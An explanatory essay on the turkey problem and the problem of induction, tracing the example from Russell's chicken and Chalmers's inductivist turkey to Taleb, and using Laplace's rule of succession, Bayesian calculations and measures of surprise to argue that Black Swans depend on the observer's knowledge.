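# The Turkey and the Butcher: Why Black Swans Depend on the Observer

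## Russell's chicken, Taleb's turkey and the butcher

The turkey problem is a thought experiment about what an observer can learn from a run of good days. Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2007) told it in *The Black Swan*, his book on rare and momentous events. People feed a turkey every day for a thousand days, and each meal strengthens its belief that people are its friends. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, a holiday on which many American families eat turkey, a butcher kills it. Taleb calls a surprise with enormous consequences a Black Swan. He concludes that the death is a Black Swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who expected it.

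The example is older than Taleb's book. Bertrand Russell wrote about a chicken in 1912, and by 1982 the philosopher of science Alan Chalmers had put a turkey into a textbook. The stories are very similar, but their authors used them differently. All of them draw on an old puzzle that philosophers call the problem of induction.

### Hume's argument

People base most of their beliefs about the future on the past. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones is called induction, and the problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies it.

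The classic statement of the problem of induction comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He set out the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and gave a shorter version in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) (Henderson 2022, *The Problem of Induction*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He did not use the word "induction" himself (*The Problem of Induction*, Princeton University introductory course text).

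In the loaf example, the premise is that every loaf so far has nourished whoever ate it, and the conclusion is that the next one will. The premise doesn't cover the next loaf, so the inference also needs the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones or, in the usual phrase, that nature is uniform. Hume asked what could support that assumption, and he allowed two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument works like a proof in geometry, where anyone who denies the conclusion contradicts himself. No such proof is available here, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes overnight and bread turns poisonous. A "probable" argument draws on experience. Here, the argument would be that nature has been uniform so far and will therefore remain so. But this inference from past to future works only if nature is uniform, which is what it was supposed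 to establish.

Hume wanted to know what this reasoning is based on. He did not deny that people reason this way, or suggest that they could stop. Scholars still dispute how destructive he meant his answer to be. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, treats it as fairly uncontroversial that Hume's overt aim was to prove that induction "is not founded on reason". The disagreement is about what Hume meant by "reason".

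Hume's argument applies to the butcher as much as to the turkey. The butcher expects his customers to want turkey this November because they have wanted it every November so far, and he expects the knife to cut because knives have cut before. If Hume is right, neither the butcher nor the turkey can justify such expectations without circular reasoning. Both rely on induction, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere.

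### Russell's chicken

Russell's chicken appears in the sixth chapter, *On Induction*, of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), a short introduction to philosophy for general readers. The chapter begins with the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Everyone holds it, and the natural reason to give is that the sun always has risen. Someone who wants a better reason can appeal to the laws of motion, but the only ground for trusting those laws tomorrow is that they have held until today, so the same doubt applies to them.

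Russell then separates the psychological fact that repetition causes people and animals to expect more of the same from the question of whether it gives them any good reason to. The chicken illustrates the psychological fact and comes at the end of a list of habits: people expect food that looks a certain way to taste a certain way, a horse resists leaving its accustomed road, and domestic animals look for food when they see the person who usually brings it. Russell calls these expectations "rather crude" and liable to mislead. The man who has fed the chicken all its life finally wrings its neck, and Russell remarks that the bird would have done better with "more refined views" about how uniform nature is.

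Russell is recommending better generalisations, so his joke is less sceptical than it may seem. A page later he explains what refining a generalisation involves. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" is a rule with exceptions, such as balloons and aeroplanes. The laws of motion and gravitation explain both the bodies that fall and those that fly, so balloons and aeroplanes are not exceptions to them. Science habitually replaces the first sort of rule with the second. For the chicken, the refined view would presumably be a generalisation about why people keep chickens, which would predict both the feeding and the neck-wringing.

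That remedy doesn't solve Russell's main problem. Even someone who has found laws with no known exceptions needs a reason to think they will continue to hold. Russell argues that the past can't supply one. Every past day was once in the future, so we have experience of "past futures", but we have none of "future futures", and we can't assume the second will resemble the first without arguing in Hume's circle. Russell concludes that we must either accept a principle of induction on its own "intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for expectations about the future. The first option makes the principle something people know independently of experience, and Howard Sankey argues in *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* that this defence does not succeed.

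Russell returns to the chicken in the harder part of the chapter. He concedes that about the sunrise "we may be in no better a position than the chicken", and he cites its fate again to explain why repetition can make something probable but never completely certain. But his principle of induction, as he states it, says that the more often A has gone together with B, with no known failure, the more probable it is that they will go together next time, and that with enough cases this probability approaches certainty without limit. If A is the man's arrival and B is the food that follows, the chicken was right to grow more confident each day.

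Russell added that probability "is always relative to certain data", which comes close to Taleb's later point. In his example, a man who had seen a great many white swans might soundly argue that probably all swans are white, and the existence of black swans would not show that he had reasoned badly. A man who also knew that colour varies a good deal within many animal species would trust the inference less, but the first man's estimate would still be correct on the evidence he had.

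Late in life, Russell called this habit "animal expectation" in *Non-Demonstrative Inference*, a chapter of *My Philosophical Development*, and described a gradual development from it to the laws of quantum physics. He observed that an animal whose expectations were usually mistaken would die, so evolution has made such expectations right more often than wrong, and the chicken's were right on every day but one.

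### The inductivist turkey

Chalmers (1976) wrote *What is This Thing Called Science?* as an introduction to the philosophy of science. The book criticises inductivism, the view that scientists derive their laws by generalising from observed facts. The second edition, published in 1982, includes a story about an inductivist turkey. On its first morning at the farm, the turkey is fed at 9 a.m. Before drawing a conclusion, it collects observations on Wednesdays and Thursdays, on warm and cold days, and in rain and dry weather. Eventually its "inductivist conscience" is satisfied and it infers that it is always fed at 9 a.m. The inference proves false on Christmas Eve, when the farmer cuts the turkey's throat.

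The bird in Russell's *On Induction* is a chicken, and it does no research, but many people believe this turkey is his. CCCOnline's *Problems with Induction*, a chapter in an American college textbook, reprints the 1982 passage and credits the idea to him. Chalmers may have encouraged the mistake in the third edition, which shortens the story, leaves out the weather and introduces the example as one "attributed to Bertrand Russell".

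Unlike Russell's chicken, Chalmers's turkey can't be blamed for crude habits, because it has followed the rules. The third edition of *What is this thing called Science?* lists the conditions an inductivist would naturally place on a good inference: the observations must be numerous and cover a wide variety of circumstances, and none may conflict with the proposed law. The turkey of 1982 meets all three conditions and still reaches a false conclusion.

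Chalmers concludes only that an inductive argument can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and so is not logically valid. His discussion of the second condition raises a deeper problem, which is how to decide which variations count. Somebody testing whether metals expand when heated should vary the metal, and perhaps the pressure, but not the colour of the experimenter's socks. People can tell the difference only because they already know something about metals. If they got that knowledge by induction too, they needed still earlier knowledge to decide what to vary then, and so on without end. Chalmers considers this regress a more serious problem for inductivism than Hume's circle, because every attempt to justify basic principles, even in logic, meets a circle of that kind.

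He does not apply the point to his turkey, but it fits. Rain and weekdays were as irrelevant for the turkey as the socks were in his other example. The circumstance worth varying was the time left until Christmas, and the turkey would have thought to record that only if it already knew something about Christmas.

### One thousand and one days

The turkey version of the example was at least twenty-five years old when Taleb's book came out, but Taleb mentions only Russell. In a footnote to *The Black Swan*, he explains that since Russell's example used a chicken, his own is "the enhanced North American adaptation". Taleb's version replaces Christmas with Thanksgiving and adds the butcher's point of view.

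Taleb also had a different subject from Russell and Chalmers. His prologue defines a Black Swan by three marks:

1. It is an outlier. It lies outside regular expectations, "because nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility".
2. It has an extreme impact.
3. After it has happened, people make up explanations that cause it to look predictable.

The name "Black Swan" comes from the Old World belief that all swans were white, which held until Europeans reached Australia. In a footnote to a later edition of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb warns against confusing his capitalised Black Swan with the philosophers' lower-case one. The philosophers' logical problem concerns the possibility of an exception, while Taleb is concerned with the outsized part that exceptional events play in wealth, war and history. The discovery of black swans in Australia upset some ornithologists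 but had no extreme impact on anyone. Taleb also distinguishes Black Swans from "gray" swans, which are rare and consequential events that people with the right tools can at least expect to happen at some time.

Taleb introduces the turkey in chapter 4, "One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker". He begins with imagined pranks, such as sliding an ice cube down a self-important executive's back, and presents Russell's example as a nastier surprise of the same kind. After telling the story briefly, he asks what the turkey can learn from yesterday about tomorrow. "A lot, perhaps," he answers, but a little less than it thinks, and that little may make all the difference. His verdict is harsher in the caption to his chart of the thousand and one days, where he writes that the history of the process "tells you nothing about what is to happen next". The two statements are hard to reconcile,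 and the dispute over what the example proves about induction depends largely on which one a reader takes seriously.

What worries Taleb most is that the turkey's experience may have had "a negative value". Its confidence rose with every friendly feeding while the slaughter drew nearer, so it felt safest when the danger was greatest. A bird with no record to go on would also have been ignorant of the danger, but it would not have been reassured. The coincidence is less mysterious than it sounds, because confidence that only rises while things go well must be highest on the last good day, whatever ends the good days. A pet turkey that lived to old age would have been just as confident after a thousand feedings.

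Taleb then applies the story to people, most often in finance. He quotes E. J. Smith, who allegedly said in 1907 that in all his years at sea he had never been in an accident worth speaking about, and who five years later was captain of the *Titanic*. In September 2006 the investment fund Amaranth lost close to $7 billion in a few days, shortly after assuring investors that it had twelve risk managers. Taleb comments that a hundred and twelve would have done no better, since they would all have been studying the same past. His best example is the large American banks, which had earned steady profits by lending to countries in South and Central America. In the summer of 1982 the borrowers defaulted together and wiped out, by his account, nearly everything the banks had ever made. The banks' steady profits came from the danger itself, because they were paid each year for bearing the risk of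 default. Captain Smith's record is a weaker example, because decades without a shipwreck are some evidence of good seamanship, and his quiet voyages did not make the collision more likely.

### The butcher

Taleb introduces the butcher a few pages later, in a single sentence under the heading "A Black Swan Is Relative to Knowledge". The missing meal on the thousand and first day is a Black Swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who expects it. Taleb infers that a Black Swan is "a sucker's problem", meaning that it occurs relative to a person's expectations. He restated this position more bluntly in later editions.

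The passage shows that the first of the three marks has to be corrected to mean that nothing the observer knows points convincingly to the event. The prologue's phrase "nothing in the past" makes this sound like a fact that holds for everybody. But earlier Thanksgivings, the price of feed and the existence of a butcher all pointed to the slaughter, and the turkey knew of none of them.

The second mark, extreme impact, is also relative to the observer, although Taleb does not mention this here. The slaughter is a catastrophe for the turkey but ordinary work for the butcher. The third mark, explanation in hindsight, hardly fits the turkey at all, because the turkey is dead by then. The explanation has to come from someone else, perhaps surviving turkeys or a reader who finds the outcome obvious from the word "Thanksgiving".

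If Black Swans depend on what people know, people can remove some of them by learning more. Taleb says they can do this through science or by keeping an open mind. He adds that science can also create Black Swans by leading people to believe that some disaster cannot happen. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on the methods of two Nobel-winning economists and collapsed in 1998.

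The rest of the chapter traces the problem back before Hume, through the eleventh-century theologian Al-Ghazali to Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of about the second century. Taleb does not join them. He says Hume was a radical sceptic in his study but dropped his doubts in daily life because he could not live with them. Taleb claims to do the opposite, saving his doubts for matters with practical consequences. He says that, in a way, all he cares about is "making a decision without being the turkey".

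## What a thousand feedings can and cannot tell the turkey

To avoid the turkey's fate, we need to know what mistake it made, but Taleb's two remarks about its record point to different mistakes. Under his chart, he writes that the turkey can learn "nothing" about the next day from a thousand feedings, which would mean it should not have drawn any conclusion from them. His other remark is that it can learn a little less than it thinks, which would mean it was right to learn from them but inferred too much. We can work out what the turkey should have believed by using a standard formula for unbroken records of this kind.

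### The rule of succession

In 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published his rule of succession, which gives something that has happened on all of n occasions a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of happening on the next. By this rule, after 1,000 feedings the turkey should expect another with a probability of 1001/1002, or about 99.9%.

The rule assumes that food arrives each morning with a fixed chance θ, regardless of what happened the day before, just as a bent coin has a fixed chance of landing heads. The turkey doesn't know θ and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For any given θ, the probability of n feedings in a row is θⁿ, and the average of this over all values of θ is 1/(n+1). Before the first feeding, the turkey therefore gives a run of 1,000 feedings a probability of 1/1001 and a run of 1,001 a probability of 1/1002. Dividing the second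 by the first gives 1001/1002, the turkey's probability of being fed again after 1,000 feedings.

The same method works for longer stretches. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, give the probability of z further successes in a row as (n+1)/(n+z+1). For the turkey, this is 97% for the next thirty days, 73% for the next year and 1001/2001, about 50%, for another thousand days. The probability falls towards zero as the stretch gets longer, so a turkey that follows Laplace assigns zero probability to being fed for ever.

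In *The Black Swan*, Taleb's turkey holds the much stronger belief that daily feeding is "the general rule of life". Laplace's rule would not support that belief however long the record. On this calculation, Taleb's milder remark is right: the turkey has learned a lot about tomorrow and much less about the next three years.

But the turkey died the next day, when the rule made it most confident. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the story to warn against such confidence and, according to JMP, calls it the "turkey illusion". City A.M.'s review of his book *Risk savvy* retells a version in which the turkey understands basic probability theory. After 100 days, the turkey is almost certain that the farmer's arrival means food (Laplace's rule would give 101/102, or 99%), but the farmer kills it for Christmas. Gigerenzer (2014) distinguishes risk, where people know all the alternatives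 and their probabilities, as in a lottery, from uncertainty, where they don't. In these terms, the turkey mistakes uncertainty for risk.

Another explanation is that the turkey had too little data. *Solving the Problem of Induction* (2023) calculates that after two months of feeding, the turkey should have been only 45.8% confident that its daily chance of food was above 99%, so its death was no great surprise. This is reasonable for two months, but the same formula, 1 − 0.99<sup>n+1</sup>, gives more than 99.99% after a thousand feedings. More feedings would only have made Taleb's turkey more confident, so the problem must be the assumption that the daily chance of food is fixed.

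The butcher feeds the bird reliably until the Wednesday before Thanksgiving and then stops for good, which breaks the rule's assumption that each morning is like another toss of the same bent coin. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies the rule to human lives, where the same assumption fails. The rule gives a ten-year-old child a probability of 11/12 of living another year and an 80-year-old man 81/82, so the old man looks safer. Insurance tables show the opposite pattern. In the figures that *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) takes from them, a woman of 79 can expect another ten years and a woman of 90 fewer than five.

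Laplace knew that his rule ignored what a person understands about causes. Taking history to be 5,000 years old, he put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes him adding that the number would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan later went further and called the rule's probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge may raise. Both men had in mind cases where understanding raises confidence. The turkey is a counterexample to De Morgan's claim, because understanding why people feed it would have lowered its confidence.

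### A turkey that suspects a butcher

Taleb calls the general difficulty the inverse problem. People see events but not the probabilities behind them, and many different sets of probabilities fit the same events but lead to different predictions. A turkey that understood this would consider more than one explanation for why it is being fed.

Suppose that on its first morning the turkey gives a probability of 1/2 to being a pet that people will keep for ever, and 1/2 to being slaughtered on an unknown day, equally likely to be any day from the first to the two-thousandth. To make the arithmetic easier, suppose there are 4,000 such turkeys. Half are pets, and the other 2,000 belong to a butcher who kills one a day. No turkey knows which kind it is.

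On the first morning, one of the 4,000 turkeys is about to die. After 1,000 days, the butcher has killed 1,000 birds and 3,000 are still alive. He owns a third of them and will kill one the next day. After 1,999 days, 2,001 birds are still alive. The butcher owns only one of them, and he will kill it the next morning. The last column of the table shows what a turkey would believe if it just followed Laplace's rule.

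| Days survived | Belief in the butcher | Chance of slaughter the next day | Laplace's chance of no food the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.025% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.033% | 0.1% |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A surviving turkey rightly becomes steadily more confident that it has no butcher. Meanwhile, its chance of dying the next day doubles, because the butcher, if there is one, has fewer days left to choose from. So Taleb's observation that the turkey feels safest when the danger is greatest can hold even for a bird that reasons correctly. However, as far as the bird can tell, its chance of dying the next day never rises above 1 in 2,001.

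Surprisingly, the suspicious turkey is less worried about tomorrow than the turkey that follows Laplace. After 1,000 days, its estimate of the danger is a third as large, and the two estimates meet only at the very end. Thinking of the butcher has given it a hypothesis that later evidence can support, but has not by itself frightened it.

How much a turkey can learn from its feedings depends on how likely they were under each explanation it considers. A pet was certain to last 1,000 days and a butcher's bird had an even chance, so the feedings double the odds that the turkey is a pet. If the turkey had instead suspected a butcher who always waits until day 1,001, the thousand feedings would have been certain either way, and its belief in the butcher would have stayed at 50%. Taleb's claim that the turkey learns "nothing" is exactly right in that case, but it is an exaggeration whenever the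 butcher might have killed the bird earlier.

With other alternatives, the same thousand feedings can look like overwhelming evidence of safety. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving half of the initial probability to the claim that a pattern never fails, and the other half to Laplace's unknown fixed chance. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that n successes then favour "never fails" by a factor of n+1. After 1,000 feedings, a turkey reasoning this way would be 99.9% sure that they would never stop. Haldane's proposal answered a common complaint that Laplace's rule gave too little confidence in general laws. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that this low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". The proposal seems a sensible repair for general laws, but it makes the turkey's position worse. Changing only the list of alternatives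 makes the record favour safety by a factor of 1,001, where before it counted against the butcher by a factor of two.

This also helps with a distinction that Taleb draws in the chapter of *The Black Swan* after the turkey's. Someone who has watched only the first thousand days can truthfully report no evidence of a coming Black Swan. People soon misremember this as evidence that no Black Swan is coming, which Taleb calls the round-trip fallacy. His example is doctors, who record "No Evidence of Disease" after a clear scan. He goes too far when he insists that there is no such thing as evidence of no disease, because a clear scan is good evidence of health if the scanner would probably have found a tumour. It is worthless only if the scanner could not have seen one. The feedings are closer to the worthless scan, since a butcher who planned to kill the turkey would feed it too.

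### The flock that vanished

Suppose that on day 1,000 the turkey learns that last year's flock vanished in November. Suppose also that this happens on 90% of farms with a butcher and on 1% of farms without one, where a fox or a sale might explain it. Of the 3,000 turkeys still alive, 1,000 belong to a butcher and 2,000 are pets, so 900 turkeys with a butcher and 20 pets would hear this news. Since 900 of the 920 turkeys that hear it are due for slaughter, the turkey should raise its estimate of the probability that it belongs to a butcher from 33% to about 98%.

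A thousand feedings had moved the odds by a factor of two towards safety, and a single observation moved them by a factor of 90 the other way. The size of the effect does depend on the timing. After 1,999 days the same news would raise belief in the butcher only to about 4%, because by then he would have killed nearly all his birds. A clever turkey would also use the month. Once it knows about November, it has no reason to spread its fears evenly over 2,000 days. (One shouldn't press the farming details too far, since a thousand days takes in two earlier Thanksgivings, which the bird somehow survived.)

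The turkey could hardly have got this information from its own life. Taleb estimates that people need about 3,000 days of data to judge the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and about 15,000 days for one that happens once in 5,000. "The rarer the event, the more theory you need," he writes. A turkey's own slaughter happens only once, and the turkey does not survive to record it. But the deaths of other turkeys are also data, so theory is not the only remedy. *Solving the Problem of Induction* gives the example of a cow that has lived on the farm for ten years and would naturally conclude that a turkey is likely to die at Thanksgiving. The cow can infer this from the ten Novembers it has seen, without a theory of American holidays.

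### The butcher relies on induction too

The turkey and the butcher both generalise from past cases. A butcher with twenty years in the trade has seen twenty Thanksgivings. Using only Laplace's rule, he would put the chance of a demand for turkeys this year at 21/22, or about 95%, which is less confident than the turkey was of being fed. His forecast is still better, because he counts Thanksgivings rather than mornings and has other evidence, such as this year's orders.

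Gigerenzer describes a similar choice in estimating the risk of a nuclear accident. An analyst can count earlier accidents or study the plant's design, and the two estimates may differ greatly. The turkey can only count feedings, while the butcher knows the plan behind them, although he too relies on experience to expect that the plan will work as usual.

The main philosophical objection to using the turkey as an argument against induction is that two observers on the same farm both reason from past to future, and one of them gets it right. The example therefore can't show that such reasoning fails. The turkey goes wrong because its evidence is narrow and it leaves out a hypothesis. Chalmers's turkey, which checked its meals in all kinds of weather, had the same gap in its evidence as Taleb's.

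The physicist David Deutsch draws a more radical conclusion in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He imagines that the farmer brings Russell's chicken more food than usual. If the chicken thinks the farmer is kind, it will infer that he has become kinder and that it has less to fear. If it thinks he is fattening it for slaughter, it will infer that the slaughter is close. The same feedings support opposite predictions, so Deutsch argues that nobody can extrapolate from observations without first having an explanation of them. On his account, the chicken must already have had a false explanation, perhaps that the farmer was fond of chickens. The usual moral is that repeated observations cannot justify a theory. Deutsch thinks this concedes too much to inductivism, because it accepts that the chicken could have reached its theory by extrapolating.

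Deutsch is right that a record has to be interpreted, but his further claim that the observations justify neither prediction is harder to accept. If farmers who are fattening birds increase the ration more often than kind farmers do, extra food is a reason to suspect fattening, just as the vanished flock was a reason to suspect a butcher.

He would reject this reply, because he opposes attaching probabilities to explanations. *the worldview of david deutsch*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes his reason. The theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun is an explanation, but its denial explains nothing, yet the probability calculus requires the probabilities of the two to add up to 1. This objection may not defeat calculations like the turkey's, which compare two definite stories, but it does expose a weakness in them. The turkey divided all the probability between being a pet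 and being raised for the butcher, leaving none for foxes or bankrupt farmers. A turkey that had allowed for the butcher would therefore be as astonished by a fox as Taleb's turkey was by the butcher.

A better list of hypotheses would not free the butcher from Hume's circle. The calculations don't either, because each begins by assuming how future days relate to past ones. Howard Sankey similarly argues in *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* that a person may know by introspection that his belief grows stronger with every case, but that this is no reason to think the world will match it. This applies to the butcher's confidence as well as the turkey's.

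Hume's question is whether the turkey had any good reason to expect food on the thousand and first morning. The slaughter has no bearing on that, because it proves only that the expectation was false. The question would be just as hard to answer if the farmer had brought food that morning.

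## What it means for a surprise to depend on the observer

The turkey and the butcher took part in the same event, but only the turkey was surprised. Taleb gave this point a single sentence when he introduced the butcher, but he later emphasized it much more. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a technical book about extreme events, Taleb (2020) calls observer dependence "a central property" of Black Swans. For example, he writes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, he writes that the worst mistake readers make is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for every observer.

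On this view, "Black Swan" describes a relation between an event and an observer. An event is a Black Swan for an observer at a particular time if it matters enormously to them and nothing they knew then gave them much reason to expect it. "Poisonous" works the same way. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, so we can't say whether it is poisonous without saying to whom, even though its effect on a dog is a matter of fact.

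*Dragons, black swans and decisions* (2020) points out that black swans may have surprised the Dutch captain Willem de Vlamingh in 1697, but not the inhabitants of Australia, whose own "black swan event" was the appearance of tall white humans. According to *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (Santoli and Siebenbrunner, 2018), a Dutch skipper called Antony Caen had already reported black swans in 1636, but people at home doubted him until de Vlamingh brought back specimens more than sixty years later.

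An event can also have a large impact on someone without surprising them. The September 11 attacks killed the hijackers but did not surprise them. Conversely, the slaughter might shock a neighbour who thought the turkey was a pet, even though the neighbour would lose nothing.

### Measuring surprise

Information theorists measure an observer's surprise at an event in bits, as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer gave the event beforehand. An event given a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds another. If an observer believes a coin is fair, seeing it land heads ten times in a row carries ten bits.

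The table applies this measure to the slaughter on day 1,001. It uses the turkeys from the earlier calculations and a butcher who was 99% sure of his plans.

| Observer | Chance given to slaughter on day 1,001 | Surprise at the day | Chance given to slaughter at some time | Surprise at the slaughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey that follows Laplace's rule | 1/1002 | 10 bits | never considered | no figure |
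| Turkey that suspects a butcher | 1/3000 | 11.6 bits | 33% | 1.6 bits |
| Turkey that also knows last year's flock vanished | 0.098% | 10 bits | 98% | 0.03 bits |
| Butcher | 99% | 0.014 bits | at least 99% | at most 0.014 bits |

The trusting turkey and the turkey that knows about the flock are equally surprised by the day of slaughter because neither knows when it will come, although the first suspects nothing and the second is almost certain that people will kill it. A turkey that paid attention to the month would be less surprised than these two but more surprised than the butcher. If, on 1 November, it spread its 98% probability of being killed evenly over the next thirty days, slaughter on any one of them would carry about 5 bits of surprise.

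The figure in the first row understates the trusting turkey's surprise, because 1/1002 is the probability it gave to a morning without food. The turkey never thought about slaughter, so strictly there is no p to put into the formula. If it had thought about slaughter and given it a probability of zero, its surprise would be infinite.

Bits measure only improbability. Any exact order of a well-shuffled pack of cards carries about 226 bits, but it astonishes nobody because nobody was counting on a different order. The butcher was counting on the slaughter, so he would have 6.6 bits of surprise if the turkey were still alive that evening. Taleb says in a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds* that when something highly expected fails to happen, that is also a Black Swan.

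### Grey swans

Grey Swans also depend on the observer, because an event is a Grey Swan only for someone whose model allows for it. Taleb gives the example of an event that is a Grey Swan for someone who uses a power law and a Black Swan for someone who uses a bell curve. A power law is a distribution in which very large events are uncommon but never negligible.

The same event can be far more surprising to one observer than to another. Suppose two risk managers at the same bank agree that it loses more than $1 million on one day in a hundred. One assumes that daily results follow a bell curve centred on zero. The other assumes a power law under which losses twice as large are always eight times as rare. Under the power law, a loss of more than $5 million occurs on one day in 12,500, or about once in fifty years of trading. Under the bell curve, it occurs on about one day in 10<sup>31</sup>,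 a period vastly longer than the age of the universe. When such a loss occurs, it carries about 14 bits of surprise for the manager who assumed the power law and more than 100 for the other.

Storms at sea are grey swans for the people who build oil platforms. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a report on risk in the offshore industry, explains that experts know fairly precisely how often waves of a given height occur. Engineers build platforms to withstand extreme waves and accept that one may still be too high. Such a wave would destroy the platform without showing that the engineers' model was wrong.

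A "dragon-king" is an extreme event that arises through an identifiable process of self-amplification. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that many financial crashes are dragon-kings, because herding and borrowing drive up prices while making the market unstable. It therefore calls Black Swans in finance a "myth". Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021), in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans*, note that the relationship between these metaphors remains unclear. If Black Swans depend on the observer, at least part of the conflict disappears, because the same crash can be a dragon-king by the way it came about and a Black Swan to those who failed to expect it.

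### Who else knows

An observer's chances of avoiding a Black Swan depend on whether anybody else can see it coming.

Sometimes another party knows an event is coming because it plans to cause it, as the butcher and the September 11 attackers did. The butcher could still have killed a turkey that knew his plans if it couldn't escape, but the hijackers needed their victims to be unprepared. *On the Plumage of Birds* argues that if people had found the risk reasonably conceivable on September 10, airliners would have had locked bulletproof doors and the attack would not have happened. Something else might have happened instead, because an enemy who knows what his victims have learned can change his plans.

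Taleb's division into victims and terrorists leaves out people who had some warning of the September 11 attacks. The psychologist Vermeulen (2025), in *The black swan paradox*, lists several earlier signs. Terrorists had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993, and in 1994 hijackers seized an Air France plane, reportedly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. A French intelligence document, which *Le Monde* later revealed, recorded a warning from Uzbek spies in 2000 that Osama bin Laden was planning to hijack planes in the United States. Vermeulen accepts that the attacks were hard to predict but denies that they were unimaginable. Like the turkey that knew about last year's flock, an official who had seen all this would have had good reason to fear an attack but no idea of the date. Such people can help potential victims by sharing what they know, which the attackers would never do.

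The bankers who lent to Latin America before the defaults of 1982 had no hidden plan like the butcher's, but unlike the turkey, they could have looked up the danger. Many Latin American governments had defaulted in the 1930s. The bankers had little reason to look, because a manager who takes a share of the profits each year, and returns nothing when the losses come, does well out of a loan that pays for ten years and then fails. Taleb complains that bankers kept their earlier bonuses after the losses of 2008, while the public seemed likely to cover the losses. Any firm that profits from a risk that only it can inspect, including an AI company, faces the same temptation.

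Such people also have a reason to call the event a Black Swan afterwards. Project Syndicate's *Black Swans of August* reports that the managers of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, and of most major banks in 2008, suggested that nobody could have expected them to allow for such a collapse. The collapse may well have surprised them, but surprise is a poor excuse for someone who was free to investigate and had been earning money by not doing so. Disclosure rules and outside inspectors can help.

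In other cases nobody knows what is coming. Taleb presents the First World War as one of these. He asks readers to set aside the explanations they learned at school and consider how much an understanding of the world on the eve of 1914 would have helped them guess what came next. Historians do not agree that the war surprised everyone. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had deliberately brought about a European war, which would make them butchers rather than turkeys. Other historians put more weight on miscalculation by several governments. Even if they are right, the general staffs had spent years planning for such a war, so its outbreak at some point can't have astonished them. Its date, length and death toll are more likely to have surprised everybody.

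A clearer example comes from the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association. Until about 1960, experts believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they had used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode there. Sharing information could not have helped an engineer in 1955, because every expert would have given him the same wrong answer, and only a bigger experiment could have corrected it.

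### Does the idea encourage helplessness?

In *WARNING* (2010), a paper about uncertainty in finance, the economists Andrew Lo and Mark Mueller call the black swan metaphor "less than helpful" because it suggests "a state of hopeless ignorance" in which people resign themselves to being battered by the unknowable.

"The Turkey and the Butcher" begins with a calculation that seems to support Taleb. An event that happens once in fifty years has a yearly probability of 2%. Someone who estimates this by counting cases in a hundred years of records will have a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), or 1.4 percentage points, which is 70% of the probability itself. But astronomers predict certain total solar eclipses very accurately, even though these are rarer still, with only 49 in ten thousand years. They calculate from the movements of the sun and moon instead of counting past eclipses.

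The paper's other examples are even closer to the turkey's situation. Researchers have built a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands heads every time, so someone who controls how a toss starts can be certain of a result that is random to most people. A statistician with an infinite record of past prices and quantities cannot work out how demand responds to price, because every observation is a point where supply and demand meet. If he adds data on household income, which shifts only demand, and production costs, which shift only supply, he can work out how both supply and demand respond to price. The new data help him because they are a different kind of evidence, as news of last year's flock was for the turkey.

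Lo and Mueller therefore agree with Taleb that uncertainty is often "in the eyes of the beholder". They recommend trying to better understand what produces the rare event, although they admit that some uncertainty will remain. In 2008, for instance, American regulators temporarily banned traders from betting against the shares of financial companies, and no trading model could have included that decision. The ban eventually covered 799 companies.

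Taleb would reply that people can protect themselves without predicting anything. He argues that they can detect and even measure fragility when they cannot measure the probability of the damaging event. Suppose a 5% fall in the market would cost a fund $1 million and a 10% fall would cost it $10 million. The fund is fragile because its losses grow much faster than the fall in the market. Its managers can discover this, and reduce their exposure, without knowing how likely a crash is or what might cause one. Taleb's "barbell" strategy reduces exposure by keeping most of an investor's money as safe as possible and risking only a small part on ventures that might pay off enormously.

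This answers the charge of helplessness for people who can easily change their exposure. Taleb says that people can refuse to drink water without evidence that it is poisonous. That is good advice for anyone who has other water. The turkey has no other food and only one life to risk. Even if it could escape, it would first have to find out about the butcher, as Lo and Mueller recommend.

### Is "Black Swan" just a word for ignorance?

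The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven has tried to make the term "Black Swan" more useful than "ignorance" by specifying the kind of ignorance involved. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to one's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes events that nobody knows about, events that others know about but the observer doesn't, and events that the observer has considered but judged too improbable to worry about.

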